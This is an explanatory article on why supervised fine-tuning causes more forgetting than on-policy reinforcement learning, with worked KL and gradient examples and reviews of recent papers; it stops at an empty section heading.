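# Making supervised fine-tuning behave more like on-policy learning: reweighting, rewritten targets and on-policy distillation

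## What supervised fine-tuning, on-policy learning and forgetting are

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts an existing language model to a new task. It trains the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, so that the model gives those answers a higher probability. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Before SFT, a model asked for the capital of France may extend the pattern with a question about the capital of Germany. After SFT on questions and answers, it replies that the capital is Paris.

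A model that learns one task through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often gets worse at others it could do before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it wrote itself, and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) and other papers report that it causes less forgetting than SFT. But reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and it teaches new facts poorly. A growing number of methods fall between the two. Comparing them requires a few definitions, mostly from reinforcement learning.

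### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network puts out one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A logit can be any real number, and a higher one means a likelier token. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities $p$ by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

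$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. The program then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each state. A language model is a policy if the state is the prompt plus everything written so far (the prefix) and the action is the next token. The notation $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ usually stands for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$ after prompt $x$ and earlier tokens $y_{<t}$.

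One small example is enough for most of the arithmetic. Suppose the model is partway through an answer and has only three possible next tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. (Logits of 4.50, 2.20 and 0 would produce these.) The next token in the demonstration is C.

### The SFT loss and its push on each logit

SFT minimises the following quantity, averaged over the demonstrations:

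$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

To compute the loss, we take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token of the demonstrated answer, and add up the results. A token with probability 1 adds nothing. In the example, C had probability 0.01, so it adds 4.6. The same loss trains the raw model on general text, except that, as Lambert notes, trainers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions. The prefix $y_{<t}$ always comes from the demonstration, even where the model would have written something else.

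To see what the loss does to the model, look at its gradient on the logits. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, treat each demonstrated token as a target distribution $Q$ that puts probability 1 on that token and 0 on every other. The gradient on the logit of token $k$ is then the model's probability minus the target's:

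$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - Q_k$$

For the three tokens this gives:

| Token | Model's probability | Target | Loss gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | +0.90 |
| B | 0.09 | 0 | +0.09 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so A's logit falls, B's falls a little and C's rises. If the demonstration had continued with A, the gradients would have been −0.10, +0.09 and +0.01, and the model would hardly have changed. SFT therefore makes its largest updates where the model gives the demonstrated token the lowest probability.

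A token's probability depends on all the logits, not only its own. If the logits could move independently, one step of size 1 would change the probabilities from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. B becomes more likely even though its logit falls, because A's logit falls much further. In a real network, the logits can't move independently, because the gradient changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. Correcting one token in one demonstration can therefore change answers to unrelated questions.

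The large push towards C is useful when C is the fact the demonstration is meant to teach, but not when C is just the first word of one phrasing and A would have started another, equally good one. The loss is the same in both cases. *ProFit* (2026), a method for choosing which tokens to train on, is motivated by the fact that SFT pushes down every token except the demonstrated one, even those that would lead to a valid paraphrase.

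### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the demonstration. The model writes its own answer $y$ to a prompt (a rollout), something scores it with a reward $r(x,y)$, and training tries to raise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) \right]$$

The awkward part is that the answers being averaged over depend on the weights. A standard identity takes care of it. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of a sum over all possible answers becomes an average that one can estimate by sampling:

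$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

This is the policy gradient. Lambert reads it as the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the answer was. In practice, trainers subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average score of several answers to the same prompt, so that better-than-average answers become more likely and worse ones less likely. The widely used algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) works this way and gives every token in an answer the same adjusted score.

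Apart from the sign convention, the SFT gradient looks much like the RL gradient. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the two side by side. The visible differences are that in SFT the answer $y$ comes from the dataset and no reward multiplies the term.

The first difference is a drawback when the model rarely produces the right answer. Suppose C is the right token in the example and only answers containing it are rewarded. The model writes C about once in a hundred tries, so the other ninety-nine rollouts contain nothing to reinforce. If C's probability were one in a million, the model would in practice never produce it.

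### Two directions of KL divergence

Another way to describe both kinds of training is as closing the gap between two probability distributions, the model's and some target's. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes out differently depending on which distribution does the averaging. Call the model being trained the student, $\pi_S$, and the target the teacher, $\pi_T$. At a single position:

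$$\text{Forward KL} = \sum_{v} \pi_T(v) \log \frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} \qquad\quad \text{Reverse KL} = \sum_{v} \pi_S(v) \log \frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs, so it is large when the student gives little probability to an output that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL averages over the student's own outputs, so it is large when the student gives high probability to an output that is unlikely under the teacher. Forward KL is called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, because a student too limited to match the teacher exactly will spread its probability over all the teacher's likely outputs under forward KL, but tends to concentrate it on one of them under reverse KL.

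Give the example a teacher that assigns A, B and C the probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The forward KL is then 3.88, practically all of it due to C, which the student neglects. The reverse KL is 2.61, practically all due to A, which the student overrates. The gradients differ more than these totals suggest. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive both. For forward KL the gradient on each logit is again student minus teacher, which here makes +0.85, +0.04 and −0.89. For reverse KL the student's own probability multiplies every term:

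$$\pi_S(v)\left( \log \frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - \text{Reverse KL} \right)$$

That gives +0.25 for A, −0.18 for B and −0.07 for C. So reverse KL lowers A's logit, barely raises C's, and raises B's more, even though the teacher assigns B a lower probability than the student does.

SFT belongs on the forward side. If $\pi^*$ is the distribution that the demonstrations come from, the SFT loss equals the forward KL from $\pi^*$ to the model plus the entropy of $\pi^*$, and the entropy is a constant that training cannot change. (With all the target's probability on C, the forward KL is just the 4.6 from before. The reverse KL would be infinite, because the student gives probability to tokens the target rules out.)

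Reinforcement learning belongs on the reverse side, at least in the common version that subtracts a penalty $\beta \cdot \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{0})$ for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Chen and colleagues go through the algebra. Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the model to this target:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{0}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

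The target is the starting model with its answers reweighted by reward, so an answer the starting model would never give also has probability zero under the target, however high its reward.

### Compounding error and DAgger

SFT trains the model to continue text that an expert wrote, but in use the model continues text that it wrote itself. The two kinds of text are alike until the model makes its first mistake. After that, the model is in a situation that no expert got into, so its training didn't cover what to do there. Each mistake therefore makes another more likely.

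Robotics researchers encountered this problem long before language-model researchers did. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, considered a learner that departs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ per step, as measured in the situations the expert visits. Over a task of $T$ steps, the learner is guaranteed only to make no more than about $\epsilon T^2$ mistakes, rather than $\epsilon T$, because it can slip at any step and may then fail at every remaining step. Such compounding can occur. They cite a sequence-prediction problem, due to Kääriäinen, whose formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps at an error rate of one in a thousand, where independent errors would add up to 0.1.

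Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It goes as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy to imitate it.
2. Let the learned policy do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to the dataset, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.
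5. After a number of rounds, keep whichever policy does best on a validation test.

They tested it on a kart-racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition. The expert's advice now covers the learner's own mistakes, so the number of mistakes grows with $u\epsilon T$ instead of $\epsilon T^2$, where $u$ is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the gain is large. If the expert cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

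Lambert suggests reading the bound as an analogy when applying it to language models. The theorem counts outright disagreements between learner and expert, whereas language-model training compares whole probability distributions, and a token that differs from the expert's is often not a mistake. The mechanism is still easy to recognise in language models. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a student that gets an intermediate step of a maths problem wrong, after which the teacher's original solution does not show how to continue.

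### Who writes the text, and how it is graded

Discussions of SFT and reinforcement learning often conflate two choices. The first is who writes the training text. Training is on-policy if the current model writes it, and off-policy if it comes from another source, such as a person, a stronger model, or an earlier version of the same model. The second is how much feedback the model gets on the text, which can be one score for the whole answer or a separate signal for every token.

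*On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, classifies three methods by these two choices. In the third, on-policy distillation, a teacher model grades each token of the student's own answers.

| Method | Who writes the text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | an outsider (off-policy) | one signal per token |
| Reinforcement learning | the model (on-policy) | one score per answer |
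| On-policy distillation | the model (on-policy) | one signal per token |

The remaining combination, stored answers with one score each, also exists, as offline reinforcement learning.

The two kinds of feedback differ in how much information they provide. A student that answers a sum with 21 and gets a reward of zero learns that 21 was wrong, but not whether it took the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning provides a fixed number of bits per answer, however long the answer, while per-token grading provides an amount that grows with length. They compare reinforcement learning to playing chess and being told only who won, and SFT to watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach.

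Song and Zheng count a student model's answers as on-policy only for the version of the student that wrote them. After a few updates the answers are stale, and having the teacher grade them again does not make them on-policy, because the prefixes still come from the old student. A dataset that the model wrote before training is therefore on-policy only for the first step. Staying on-policy requires generating new text throughout training, which is the main demand on compute, whereas SFT can reuse the same dataset.

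The direction of the KL divergence is a further choice, independent of who writes the text. Piskorz and colleagues make this explicit with a general loss for distillation, the training of a student to match a teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \rho}\left[ \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{|y|}}{|y|} \right], \qquad d_t = \mathcal{D}\big( \pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \big)$$

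Here $\rho$ is the model that writes the text, $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $d_t$ is the gap between student and teacher at position $t$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is either the forward or the reverse KL divergence. Setting $\rho$ to the teacher gives off-policy distillation, and setting it to the student gives on-policy distillation. The choice of $\rho$ determines which prefixes appear in training, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference between student and teacher at each prefix.

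In practice, researchers usually compute forward KL on the teacher's text and reverse KL on the student's, partly for convenience. With only the probability of each written token, they can estimate forward KL from the teacher's tokens and reverse KL from the student's. If they have the probabilities of all possible tokens at every position, they can compute either KL on either text. Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning change the source of the text, the KL direction and the density of feedback at once, so on their own they cannot show which change caused the difference in results.

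### Gain and forgetting as measured quantities

Chen and colleagues define two numbers. Let $\mathcal{A}(\pi, \mathcal{T})$ be the accuracy of model $\pi$ on task $\mathcal{T}$, with $\pi_0$ the model before training and $\pi_1$ the model after. The gain is the improvement on the task that the training was for:

$$\Delta_g = \mathcal{A}(\pi_1, \mathcal{T}) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_0, \mathcal{T})$$

Forgetting is the average loss over $M$ other tasks:

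$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left[ \mathcal{A}(\pi_0, \mathcal{T}'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_1, \mathcal{T}'_j) \right]$$

Retention is the same thing from the other side, meaning how much of the earlier performance survives.

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on the company's internal documents. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on IF-eval, a test of following instructions, fell from 85% to 45%. When they mixed in 30% ordinary chat data, the model scored 36% on the document questions and 79% on IF-eval. Most people would prefer this second model, even though it learned less about the documents.

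Forgetting alone is a poor way to rank methods, because a model that isn't trained forgets nothing. Milder versions of this problem are common. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reduces forgetting with almost any method. Chen and colleagues cut it tenfold in some of their SFT runs and saw less forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Comparing how much two methods forget is useful only if both have learned about as much, or if the comparison shows each method's full curve of gains on the new task against losses elsewhere.

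The result also depends on which other tasks go into the average. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, on the grounds that fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour, while Piskorz and colleagues averaged over seven benchmarks they chose themselves. Five-point drops in different papers therefore don't measure the same thing.

Average accuracy can also hide forgetting. If a model forgets a hundred facts and learns a hundred others, its accuracy stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the questions that a model got right before training and wrong after. The count must be corrected for guessing. If a model guesses at random on yes-or-no questions both before and after training, about 25% of them will look forgotten, because it gets half right the first time and then gets half of those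 wrong.

Even a corrected count does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge, because the test can also record a wrong answer when only the form of the reply has changed. Harmon and colleagues examined the errors of models with extra training on code and found that such a model may answer a question about a US president with a reply followed by a block of code, which sometimes contains the answer. Including a few worked examples in the prompt partly fixes this.

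## Why training on a model's own answers might protect its abilities

The case for on-policy training as a protection against forgetting rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Most tasks have many solutions, so policies that score equally well can give quite different answers.
2. Of these policies, on-policy training tends to reach one close to the starting model, because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives.
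3. A model that stays close to its starting point keeps its old abilities.
4. SFT would therefore forget less if it led to the same nearby policies.

Most of the evidence comes from two 2025 papers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that training on a model's own answers keeps it close to the starting model, and that this closeness protects its abilities. Chen and colleagues ask which part of reinforcement learning protects those abilities. Both papers conclude that it is the on-policy data, but they disagree about how well closeness to the starting model explains the effect.

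### Many correct policies, near and far

In the three-token example, the model gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose B and C both lead to a correct answer and A does not. Any policy that gives A zero probability then always answers correctly. If the demonstrations always use C, SFT pulls the model towards 0, 0 and 1. If we instead sample from the model and train on only the correct answers, we pull it towards 0, 0.90 and 0.10, because nine in ten of those answers contain B.

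Both policies are perfect, but the filtered one is much nearer to the starting model. Its KL divergence from the start, averaged over the new policy's choices, is 2.30, against 4.61 for the policy that always writes C. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other policy that is always correct can be as near as the filtered one. Let $p$ be the starting model, $S$ the set of correct answers and $q$ any policy that gives only correct answers. Then

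$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the term before it is zero only if $q$ is the starting model restricted to its correct answers.

With a right-or-wrong reward, each policy gradient step pushes the current model towards its own filtered answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to the nearest correct policy if the model fits the filtered answers almost exactly in each round and the policies form an exponential family. Neural networks generally don't form such a family, so for real models the theorem describes only a tendency. In the example, ordinary gradient steps would favour B by even more than nine to one, because B's larger probability also multiplies its gradient. But even a policy that always writes B is only 2.41 from the starting policy.

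### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on maths, chemistry and tool use, one task per run. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Their reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. Because a single choice of settings could make either method look better than it is, they trained dozens of models and compared the best retention each method achieved at every level of accuracy on the new task.

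Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss on the old benchmarks. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses on those benchmarks, especially in maths. The SFT chemistry runs showed the same trade-off when repeated on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The choice of demonstrations may have widened the gap. The maths demonstrations came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose long solutions look little like a small chat model's answers, and the chemistry demonstrations came from GPT-4o. The source of the demonstrations does seem to matter. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base even beat models trained with reinforcement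 learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues needed more training runs than is practical with large models to find out what predicts forgetting, so they built a toy version called ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothes. Then they trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. One set of SFT labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another used either 0 or 4, chosen at random, for even digits and either 1 or 5 for odd ones.

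They plotted the forgetting against the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the digits. The runs with reinforcement learning and with both sets of SFT labels fell on a single curve. A quadratic accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), and other measures of change did worse:

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL, averaged over the starting model's choices | 0.96 |
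| KL, averaged over the trained model's choices | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the two models' outputs | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

For the language models, the same kind of fit gave 0.71. Surprisingly, drift on the new task predicted how much performance dropped on a different one. If this holds generally, trainers can estimate forgetting without any data from the old tasks, and some already do. *GFT* (2026), which proposes a replacement for SFT, uses the average KL from the base model on the training data as a proxy for forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why drift on the new task should harm performance on the old ones.

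### An SFT dataset that beats reinforcement learning

If forgetting depends on distance from the starting model, SFT on the nearest correct labels should cause the least forgetting. In ParityMNIST, these labels are easy to compute by taking the starting model's probabilities for the ten digits, setting those with the wrong parity to zero, and scaling up the rest to sum to 1. If the starting model gives each even digit 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04 for a picture of a 4, the new distribution gives each even digit 0.20. Shenfeld and colleagues call this the oracle distribution. Ordinary SFT on labels drawn from it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and it had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting of any method they tried on the toy task.

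This result is the main reason to think that SFT can be repaired. The oracle run used the standard SFT loss on labels from a distribution fixed in advance, with no reward and no samples from the model as it trained. So the SFT loss does not by itself cause the extra forgetting, which depends on where the demonstrations pull the model. One could reduce it by changing the demonstrations, or by changing the weight given to each token, as dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) does. Shenfeld and colleagues also ran SFT on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning, and got the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. In a similar experiment with language models, Chen and colleagues found that SFT on answers generated during GRPO training gained slightly less than GRPO and forgot slightly more.

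The toy task suits the oracle unusually well, though. The network's original labels were random digits of the right parity, so the oracle labels closely resemble them. The task also has only ten possible outputs, so a modest number of labels describes the distribution well. A prompt for a language model may have an enormous number of correct answers, and nobody can write down the nearest distribution over them.

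However, the identity above shows that we can sample from the nearest correct policy by having the starting model answer each prompt several times and keeping the correct answers. Chen and colleagues trained on these answers, a method they called Self-SFT, and it caused severe forgetting.

### Answers sampled once and answers kept fresh

Chen and colleagues used four instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 2.5, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each on one task at a time: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU for general knowledge, or Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared three methods:

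- **SFT** used correct answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model.
- **Self-SFT** used the model's own answers from before training. The model answered each prompt five times, and the correct answers went into the dataset.
- **GRPO** generated new answers at every step.

Training the 1-billion-parameter Llama on MMLU lowered its average accuracy on the other tasks by 28.9 points with SFT, 34.6 with Self-SFT and 0.3 with GRPO. Drawing the data from the model itself was therefore not enough to prevent this loss.

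Self-SFT trained on data close to the model, but the model didn't stay close to its starting point. In the same experiment, the KL from the starting model was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO. A likely reason is that five answers are a very small sample of what the model might have written. The aim was to match the distribution they came from, but two passes over them can make the model confident in those particular texts. GRPO samples new answers at every step, so it doesn't keep training the model towards the same few.

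Chen and colleagues then tested a compromise, Iterative-SFT. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts), the current model writes new answers and is then trained with SFT on the correct ones. On both Qwen models, with IFEval and MMLU, Iterative-SFT matched or exceeded SFT's target accuracy and caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO. Generating answers in one batch per epoch is also simpler and more efficient than generating them at every step.

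Training recipes differ in their settings as well as in the source of their text. Piskorz and colleagues attribute most of the forgetting in their experiments to high learning rates, and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting when trainers consider retention in choosing its settings.

### Ruling out the other parts of reinforcement learning

GRPO differs from SFT in two more ways. It usually includes the KL penalty, and it multiplies each answer's gradient by the baseline-adjusted reward, called the advantage. Chen and colleagues tested both. Without the KL penalty, GRPO showed a similar trade-off between gain and forgetting in every case except the Llama models on IFEval. To test the advantage, they used REINFORCE, an older policy gradient method that uses the reward directly. These are the results for the larger models, in percentage points:

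| Model and method | IFEval: gain / drop | MMLU: gain / drop | Countdown: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
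| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE forgot little, but it often learned little too, so some of these comparisons are weak evidence. The most useful one is Qwen on Countdown, where REINFORCE gained 11.9 points and SFT gained 10.4. SFT lost 29.2 points elsewhere, while REINFORCE lost none.

Some of the apparent forgetting in these tests may be a change in the form of the answers. Chen and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat replies with those of GPT-4. Llama 8B won 41.6% of comparisons before training, 42.0% after reinforcement learning on Countdown, and 0% after SFT on Countdown. The drop to zero suggests that the model had started to treat ordinary questions like Countdown puzzles, though the score alone cannot confirm this.

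Reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers, which SFT never does. Shenfeld and colleagues tested on the chemistry task whether this protected the model. They trained one model with 1–0 Reinforce, which learns from the current model's correct answers and ignores its wrong ones, and another with SimPO, which teaches the model to prefer stored correct answers to stored wrong ones. The 1–0 Reinforce model retained about as much as one trained with GRPO, while the SimPO model forgot about as much as one trained with SFT. Penalising wrong answers therefore made no visible difference. 1–0 Reinforce is a form of SFT, repeated on correct answers that the model has just written, so it differs from Self-SFT mainly in how recently the model wrote the answers.

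### Why the number of peaks matters

These results are surprising given the usual description of the two KL directions, which suggests that mode-covering SFT should preserve old behaviour and mode-seeking reinforcement learning might abandon it. Chen and colleagues explore this puzzle with a simulation in which the model outputs a single number.

The ideal policy has two bell-shaped peaks. The one at −3 represents the old abilities and has 75% of the probability, and the one at 3.5 represents the new task and has the other 25%. How well the model does on each is measured by the overlap between its distribution and that peak, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the forward KL runs, the model trains on samples from the new peak, while in the reverse KL runs it trains on its own samples. Each run stops once the overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9, or after 1,000 steps.

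Chen and colleagues first used a model with a single peak, which began at −3.2. Its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL, so the model forgot less under forward KL, as the usual description suggests. A single bell curve cannot cover both the old and new peaks well, but forward KL stretches it, which leaves a little more probability at the old peak.

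They then gave the model two peaks, with 75% of its probability at −3.5 and 25% at 0.5. This reversed the earlier order, and reverse KL now forgot less than forward KL. Under reverse KL, the peak at 0.5 moved to 3.5 and the old peak at −3.5 stayed almost intact. Under forward KL, the overlap with the old peak fell by 0.12, because every training sample lay near 3.5 and drew probability away from the old peak. Both methods benefited from having a separate place to put the new behaviour, and forward KL forgot far less than it had with one peak.

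The reversal depends on the model partly covering the new task from the start. The model already had a spare peak with a quarter of the probability, only 3 units from where the peak needed to be. When Chen and colleagues increased this distance to between 4 and 6, reverse KL began to forget as well. The learning rate matters too. Forward KL forgot when the learning rate was 0.15, but at 0.01, the rate they used for reverse KL, it failed to learn the new peak.

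It also depends on what the target contains. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, work this out for a model that already has both peaks in the right place. Only the share of probability on the old peak, $\beta$, is left to learn. If the peaks don't overlap, forward KL on new data alone is

$$\log \frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

This is 1.39 when $\beta = 0.75$ and falls to 0 when $\beta = 0$. The best solution is therefore to drop the old peak completely, even though the model represents it perfectly. Reverse KL towards an ideal policy with a share $\alpha$ on the old peak is

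$$\beta \log \frac{\beta}{\alpha} + (1-\beta) \log \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

This is smallest when $\beta = \alpha$, so the old peak keeps its proper share. But the direction of the KL doesn't explain the difference on its own, because the comparison gives reverse KL a target that includes the old peak and forward KL one that doesn't. If $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the reverse KL grows without limit for any positive $\beta$, so minimising it would also drop the old peak. Conversely, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT data comes from the old peak, the best solution under forward KL keeps exactly that fraction.

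They also find that training with reverse KL distorts an already correct old peak less when the new peak is farther away. The distortion shrinks with a factor of $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the peaks in units of their width. This factor is about 0.6 for peaks 2 widths apart and 0.005 for peaks 6.5 widths apart. New behaviour that is clearly distinct from the old should therefore do less damage.

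The simulation does not fully explain the results on language models. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty puts the starting model's behaviour into the target, yet Chen and colleagues found that GRPO usually retained just as much without the penalty. The simulation also has no prompts, so its old and new behaviours compete for the same probability, whereas a language model's knowledge of history and its skill at Countdown appear in answers to different questions. Training on one affects the other through shared weights, which the simulation leaves out.

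### Whether closeness on one task carries over to others

Chen and colleagues also tested directly whether KL from the starting model predicts forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52. For the two smallest models, they report each run's drop in accuracy on other tasks along with its KL on the new one, which appears here in brackets:

| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
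|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, SFT | 26.2 (61.1) | 28.9 (48.4) | 24.2 (1254.7) |
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 6.9 (52.4) | 34.6 (39.3) | 25.3 (796.7) |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 (2.6) | 0.3 (4.1) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 6.2 (47.8) | 11.9 (9.2) | 29.5 (846.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 3.0 (25.0) | 14.0 (3.0) | 19.5 (896.1) |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 (1.5) | 0.5 (0.4) | 0.9 (34.9) |

GRPO has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every column, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But in four of the six comparisons between SFT and Self-SFT, the run with the larger KL forgot less. KL is even harder to compare across tasks. Llama had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing, while Qwen had a KL of 3.0 after Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. So a trainer can't determine a safe level of drift from KL alone.

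Other tests are small, and their results are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) looked at two models fine-tuned on new documents in various ways. On synthetic news articles, higher KL on the training data correlated with more forgetting in maths and instruction following, with coefficients between 0.22 and 0.54. On biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation comes from only six runs, where even a value of 0.7 could easily be chance. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of drift and found that two models that had drifted almost equally far kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance.

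Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, give a theoretical reason for such mismatches. What limits forgetting on an old task is how far the model's behaviour has changed on that task's own prompts. They prove that

$$|\text{change in expected reward on the old task}| \le B \sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\, \overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL per token on the old prompts, measured on the old model's answers. For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 500 tokens, an average KL of 0.0001 per token guarantees a loss of at most about 16 points. The KL on the new task doesn't give this guarantee unless the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones to stand in for them.

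Luo and colleagues also show that models can forget substantially under reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads both images and text, on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, using recent datasets that the model was unlikely to have seen. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, average accuracy fell from 59.3% straight after training on each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%, about twice as large a drop. This fits the simulation, in which training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting once the new task was far from anything the model already did.

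A KL penalty on the current task raised GRPO's final accuracy for this model to 52.2%, but it didn't help consistently across the three model sizes tested. A method that needs no old data worked better. It finds the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them. With this method, accuracy averaged 69.7% straight after training on each task and 67.3% at the end. The model's answers to the earlier tasks' prompts also drifted much less than with GSPO, the best of the ordinary reinforcement learning methods compared.

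## Supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward

SFT uses no reward, but its gradient can be written as a reinforcement learning gradient with an implicit reward. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives this form and uses it to argue that SFT generalises worse than reinforcement learning because the implicit reward is badly behaved. Other papers derive different implicit rewards.

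### The importance-weight identity

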